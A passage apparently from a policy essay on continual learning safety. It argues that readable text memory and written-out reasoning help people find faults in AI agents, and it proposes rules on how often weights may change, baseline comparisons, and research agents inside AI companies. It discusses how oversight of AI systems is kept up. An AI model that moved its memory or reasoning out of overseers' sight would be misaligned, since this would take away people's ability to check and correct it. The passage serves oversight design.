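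Good text memory would become harder to replace as developers used it. *Angles of Attack for Continual Learning Safety* suggests that once developers have built tools around readable notes, shared those notes between agents and come to rely on them for finding faults, they would switch to a system based on weights only if it were much better. The same thing has happened with reasoning models, which write out their steps in ordinary language. Companies find that text useful for business and for safety, so a method that reasoned in unreadable numbers would now need a larger advantage to replace it. Governments and large customers could strengthen the effect by insisting on memories that people can read, edit and delete.

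A rule would be easier to keep if it set a minimum interval between weight changes, long enough for independent tests, and required every version to be compared with a fixed baseline. It could exempt recommendation systems and factory models, but it would need to cover agents that do research inside AI companies, even though this is the hardest part to check.

Lawmakers could address Patel's warning about entrenching an outdated design fairly simply, by making the rule expire after two or three years unless they renew it. By then there may be better evidence about what agents can learn from notes alone, and developers may have tests that follow a model as it changes. An expiry date would also encourage companies to wait for the limit to end, since waiting costs them less than breaking it.
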